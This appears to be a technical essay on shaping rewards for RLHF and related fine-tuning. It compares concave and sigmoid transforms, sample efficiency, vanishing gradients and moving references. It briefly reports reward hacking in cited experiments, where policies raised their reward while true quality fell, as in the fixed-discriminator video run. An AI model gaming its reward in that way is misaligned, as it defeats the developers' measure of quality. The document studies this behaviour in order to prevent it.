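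In all four options, the weight falls or stays level as the margin grows, so every objective is concave in the margin. The experiment compares only concave objectives, so it can't show whether an S-shaped one would do better.

At a margin of m, the linear weight is 0.5 − 0.2m, with an upper limit of 1 and a lower limit that worked best at 0.01. Between margins of −2 and 2, it differs from DPO's weight by at most about 0.03. The lower limit matters most for pairs that the model already separates well. At a margin of 10, the linear weight is still 0.01, while DPO's is 0.00005. Li, Xu and colleagues argue that image models need this lasting incentive to refine small details, but that a rapid decline in weight is usually acceptable for language models. Setting the lower limit higher led to over-optimization and worse images.

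### What carries over to learned rewards

A log-probability ratio measures how far the policy has moved, not the quality of a response. Suppose annotators label both the sound and the polished answer to the wine question desirable, and training has doubled the probability of each. Both have an implied reward of ln 2, or 0.69, although one answer is better. A curve applied to this number therefore determines only how long training keeps adjusting the policy on each example. It can't favour repairing a bad answer over polishing a good one.

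For the ideal policy, γ times the log-probability ratio equals the reward minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. During training, however, these two quantities can differ widely, and a method that changes the curve generally produces a different final policy.

With a learned reward, a linear transform gives ordinary RLHF, which has a well-defined ideal policy because of the KL penalty. In KTO, a linear transform rewards the policy for lowering the log-probability of an undesirable example without limit, which may be why performance on BIG-Bench Hard collapsed. That failure is therefore not an argument against training on a raw learned reward.

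Whether a curve is S-shaped or concave depends on the variable it is plotted against. KTO's sigmoid is S-shaped in the log-probability ratio, but the value of a desirable example is concave everywhere in the ratio π(y)/π₀(y) itself for any β up to 1 (the usual β is 0.1). The ranking of shapes in these experiments therefore doesn't transfer directly to curves applied to a reward model's scores.

The concern about noisy examples still applies here, because a good response with a very low score misleads training much as a wrong label does. Flattening the curve at low scores limits the damage in both cases, but the model then learns less from responses that really are terrible.

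How much that drawback matters depends on what the developer measures. These comparisons measured win rates, correct answers and average image scores, but not the quality of the worst outputs. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that giving desirable examples equal or slightly greater total weight than undesirable ones usually worked best, probably because most benchmarks reward good outputs more than they penalize bad ones. For tasks such as preventing toxic text, they suggest giving undesirable examples more weight.

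## Sample efficiency

Sample efficiency is how much a model improves per response sampled during training. It matters because a developer has to generate and score every response before the model can learn from it. Comparisons of finished models don't show how much sampling each one needed.

A transform can do well on sample efficiency and badly on other measures. Improvement per unit of KL divergence relates a policy's quality to the distance it has moved, regardless of how many samples that took. Final quality is the level at which more training stops helping, and it can be high even if progress was slow. Wang and colleagues compared policies at similar divergences after 20,000 steps each, so their results don't show whether the log-sigmoid would have reached a given win rate sooner than the raw reward.

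### How a transform could save samples

With the raw reward, part of every update improves responses that are already good. The log-sigmoid nearly eliminates this part of the update, so responses to weak prompts might improve faster.

At a fixed learning rate, however, the transform can't speed up learning on a single prompt in isolation. The log-sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1, so the transform never widens the gap between two responses' rewards. Any speedup has to come from removing competition between prompts.

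Prompts in a batch compete for a share of the update, whose size optimizers such as AdamW keep roughly constant. If the prompts' gradients under the raw reward are equal in size and orthogonal to one another, each of n prompts moves the parameters 1/√n of the fixed step length in its own direction. When a tenth of the prompts are weak and the transform removes the gradients of the rest, each weak prompt moves the parameters √10 times as far, or about 3.2 times. When half are weak, the factor is about 1.4. Prompts also compete for the KL budget and for the model's shared parameters.

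But the model still has to generate responses to the strong prompts. In the example where a tenth of the prompts are weak, nine samples in ten contribute almost nothing to the update. A developer could save more compute by skipping prompts whose recent responses were all far above the reference and sampling the weak ones more often. The developer can identify both kinds of prompt from the centred rewards, with or without a transform.

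### When bad samples run out

As the model improves, it produces fewer of the bad responses that the transform is meant to emphasize. In the wine example at a KL divergence of 0.20, the policy trained on the log-sigmoid gave the ruinous answer 1.9% of the time. At that rate, a group of eight responses contains at least one ruinous answer with probability 1 − 0.981⁸, or about 14%. If the rate falls to 0.1%, only about 0.8% of groups contain one.

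Giving the rare sample more weight doesn't solve this, because a transform only reweights the responses that the policy produces and doesn't add new ones. At a rate of 0.1%, a batch of 1,000 responses contains one ruinous answer on average, but more than a third of such batches contain none. Multiplying the advantage of every ruinous answer by ten makes both the average push against them and its random variation ten times as large, so the push is just as unreliable as before.

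Drawing more responses per prompt helps but takes more compute. If 0.1% of responses are ruinous, drawing 64 instead of eight raises the chance of seeing one to 6%. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) studies the opposite case, hard problems on which correct answers are rare. Raising the number of responses per problem from 16 to 64 improved results in every setting. Even with 64, models did worse without a preliminary training stage that made them more competent at the start. The corresponding remedy for rare bad responses is to search for them more effectively, as RePULSe does by training a second model to find them.

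### Reward spread and learning speed

A prompt also provides little training signal when all its likely responses have nearly the same transformed reward. Every advantage is then close to zero, so the policy-gradient update almost vanishes, whether the responses are all excellent or all terrible.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a precise version of this. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the length of the gradient for a prompt is at most

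6LJs^(2/3),

where s is the standard deviation of the reward under the current model, L is the response length in tokens, and J measures how strongly the model's outputs react to its parameters. The gradient in PPO vanishes in the same way. An optimizer that rescales the whole batch doesn't help, because a prompt with a small spread still contributes little compared with the others.

Reinforcement learning can fail to reach high rewards in a reasonable time even when the model doesn't have to sample good answers. Researchers tested this on classification tasks with so few possible labels that they could calculate the gradient exactly, without sampling. They first trained each model to spread its probability over several random labels per example, then rewarded a single correct label. On some examples, the correct label was not among those the model had learned to give, so its likely answers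 all earned the same low reward. Reinforcement learning with exact gradients couldn't achieve high rewards on these examples in a reasonable time, but supervised training, which shows the model the correct label, quickly succeeded.

Their language-model experiments had similar results. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, and raising the learning rate made the result worse. Supervised training before reinforcement learning raised the average reward to 0.54. The models were small and older, and none of the rewards came from human feedback.

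*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory from one update to a whole run. With exact gradients and very small steps, the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount has a lower bound proportional to v^(−1/3), where v is the initial per-prompt reward variance, averaged over prompts. Cutting this variance to an eighth therefore doubles the lower bound.

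One experiment used a strong reward model as the true reward. A modified version ranked all responses identically but shrank the differences between their rewards, reducing the variance from 0.256 to 0.111. Five ordinary reward models ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly but had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. During training of Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, the true reward rose much more slowly with the modified version than with less accurate reward models.

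A saturating transform has a similar effect on good responses, since it also keeps their ranking and shrinks the gaps between them. But accuracy still had advantages. With longer training on a learned reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also typically reached a given true reward at a lower KL divergence. Training on a reward can thus be slow per sample but efficient per unit of KL. Razin and colleagues note that earlier work on transforming rewards for RLHF had not examined the effect on policy-gradient optimization.

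### Strong and weak prompts

The next table shows how much spread in reward remains after each transform. Each prompt has two equally likely responses, with raw rewards one point below and one point above the centre, so the raw reward always has a standard deviation of 1.

| Centre of the two responses | Raw reward | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1 | 0.997 | 0.003 |
| −3 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
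| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The log-sigmoid keeps nearly all the spread in rewards when a prompt's responses are weak and removes nearly all of it when they are strong, while the sigmoid removes it in both cases.

If there are two responses, each with its own policy parameter, and no KL penalty, the number of steps needed to raise the better response's probability from 50% to 90% is inversely proportional to the spread. Compared with the raw reward, the log-sigmoid needs 6% more steps on the prompt centred at −3 and 18 times as many on the one centred at 3. The sigmoid needs about 20 times as many on both. Group normalization would even out these differences but also remove the priority for weak prompts.

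Slow learning on strong prompts is only a loss if there was something worth learning. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, give a useful bound on how much there is to gain. With a KL coefficient of γ, the ideal policy raises the average reward by at least

(V/R) × (1 − e^(−R/γ)),

where V is the variance of the reward under the starting model and R is the reward's range. If we apply this to the log-sigmoid at γ = 0.1, the guaranteed gain is 0.47 for the prompt centred at −3 and 0.018 for the one centred at 3.

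The policy has little transformed reward left to gain on the strong prompt, so learning slowly there does little harm by that measure. But if the developer set the reference too low, the model would be slow to make improvements that users want.

### Sigmoid rewards that stall

The sigmoid can slow early learning if its reference is set too high. Fu and colleagues tried an S-shaped curve shifted to the right, so the untrained policy's rewards fell on its flat lower part. Early win rates were lower, and reward hacking followed once the rewards had passed the steep part. The log-sigmoid doesn't have this problem, because it is steepest far below the reference.

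In *SHIFT*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) observed a more serious slowdown when training video generators. Their reward came from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real videos from generated ones. Its raw score is the logit of the probability that a video is real. When they used the probability as the reward, it saturated near 0 or 1, the advantages shrank almost to zero, and training effectively stalled. With raw logits, and advantages clipped to between −10 and 10, the model kept learning. The paper gives no figures for this comparison.

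The method was sensitive to shrinking advantages for two reasons. It doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so nothing restores the lost spread. It also gives the reward term a hundredth of the weight of a supervised term on real videos. A larger weight might have offset some of the shrinkage.

The result is also weaker evidence against the log-sigmoid than it first appears. In one run with raw scores, the average reward on held-out examples rose from −5.15 to −2.22. The sigmoid's slope at those values is 0.006 and 0.09, while the log-sigmoid's is 0.99 and 0.90. That run combined two discriminators, so these averages give only rough positions on the curve. But if most generated videos scored well below zero, the sigmoid's flat lower end caused the stall, and a log-sigmoid reward would have kept most of the signal.

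### Log-probability against probability

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares training language models with q as the reward and with log q, which is a concave function of q. Here q is the probability that the model would give a known reference answer after writing out its reasoning.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and DeepScaleR, for models with 3 billion parameters. In greedy decoding the model always picks the most likely next token, and in sampling it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities.

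| Model and problems | Greedy, trained on log q | Greedy, trained on q | Sampled, trained on log q | Sampled, trained on q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 43.3 | 44.2 | 34.7 | 41.4 |
| Qwen, MATH | 56.8 | 56.5 | 44.2 | 53.3 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 32.4 | 31.8 | 18.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 37.9 | 38.7 | 25.8 | 36.8 |

With greedy decoding, training on q and training on log q did about equally well. With sampling, training on q was better by 7 to 11 points, as we should expect, since the sampled success rate is the average of q. Training on log q gave much higher average log-probabilities, because it heavily penalizes a model that gives the right answer almost no chance. Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe models trained on log q as avoiding being confidently wrong.

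When the reference answers were long mathematical proofs, training Llama on log q lowered its perplexity from 3.62 to 3.04, while training on q left it at 3.62. Perplexity is lower when the model assigns the reference text a higher probability.

Learning needs rewards that differ between responses, and the logarithm restores that difference when the probability q of a long text is tiny. At Llama's initial average log-probability of about −1.29 per token, a 200-token proof has a probability of roughly 10⁻¹¹². If one line of reasoning makes the proof a hundred times as likely as another does, their values of q still differ by practically nothing, but their values of log q differ by 4.6.

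The log-sigmoid would not necessarily speed up training on a learned reward in the same way. The logarithm of a probability q has slope 1/q, so it greatly magnifies differences between very small probabilities. A raw reward z is already on a logarithmic scale, and log σ(z) has a slope below 1 with respect to z, so it magnifies nothing. Taking the logarithm can therefore make training on a probability workable, but a reward model's raw score already spreads out the low values.

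The proofs are also weak evidence about reinforcement learning itself. Because the reward depends directly on the model's parameters, the gradient includes a term that trains the model to write the reference answer. This term has full weight when the reward is log q, but when the reward is q, it is multiplied by q and disappears. During training on log q, Llama's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to about 9, including formatting, and its perplexity matched that of supervised training. The model seems to have learned almost entirely from the supervised term.

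### Raising the reference during training

Razin and colleagues also prove that the best reward for one starting policy can be poor for another, because the spread of rewards depends on which responses the policy is likely to give. By the same reasoning, a curve that suits a policy early in training may be too flat for it later. A developer could restore the signal by raising the reference as the model improves.

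In the earlier example, a prompt's rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the reference is the starting model's 85th percentile, and the log-sigmoid's slope at the average response starts at 0.74. After the average reward has risen by 5 points, the slope is 0.019. Moving the reference to the current policy's 85th percentile raises the slope about 40-fold, back to 0.74.

Wang et al. and Fu et al. both kept their references fixed. The closest tests of a moving reference changed something slightly different, and their results were mixed. Fu et al. tried clipping at a limit that followed the average reward, but this failed. Liu et al. trained very small models on the worst tenth of responses, which acts like a rising cap, and this worked well.

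In SHIFT, Ye and colleagues kept retraining the discriminator on the newest generated videos, which updates the standard of comparison. At the seventh pass through the data, runs with and without retraining both scored about 84.8 on overall quality. By the ninth pass, the run with a fixed discriminator had fallen to 81.9 even though its reward was still rising, while the run with retraining had stayed between 84.6 and 84.8. Retraining thus did more to prevent reward hacking than to speed up learning. By contrast, raising a reference leaves the reward model unchanged, so it would restore the incentive to seek higher scores without making those scores more reliable.

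A simple case shows how much protection is lost. Suppose the starting model's rewards for a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation s, and the reference always equals the current policy's average. The ideal policy then raises the average by s²/(2γ), exactly half the rise under the raw reward, because log σ(z) equals z/2 plus a function that is symmetric around the reference and doesn't shift the average. With s = 1 and γ = 0.1, the average rises by 5 points, compared with 10 for the raw reward and about 1.7 when the reference stays at the starting model's average.

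Raising the reference also changes what counts as "good enough". The model can meet a fixed reference, and further improvement then counts for little. If the reference follows the policy, a response has to beat the model's usual response to be good enough, so the model can never meet the standard permanently. Once nearly all its answers to the wine question were sound, a sound answer would count as mediocre, and training would again push the model to polish its answers.

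If each prompt's reference moves with the policy's responses to that prompt, the priority for weak prompts disappears too. Suppose two prompts start with an average z of −1, and training improves the first by 4 points and the second not at all. With fixed references, their averages become 3 and −1, so the slope is 0.05 on the first and 0.73 on the second. Separate moving references would return both averages to −1 and make the slopes equal. Raising both references by 2 points, the average improvement, gives averages of 1 and −3. The slopes are then 0.27 and 0.95, which restores some signal on the first prompt while keeping priority on the second.

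A developer could also raise the references in a few steps, each time using new human comparisons to check that responses above the old level really are better. People would then still decide what counts as "good enough", though the new comparisons would add to the cost of training.
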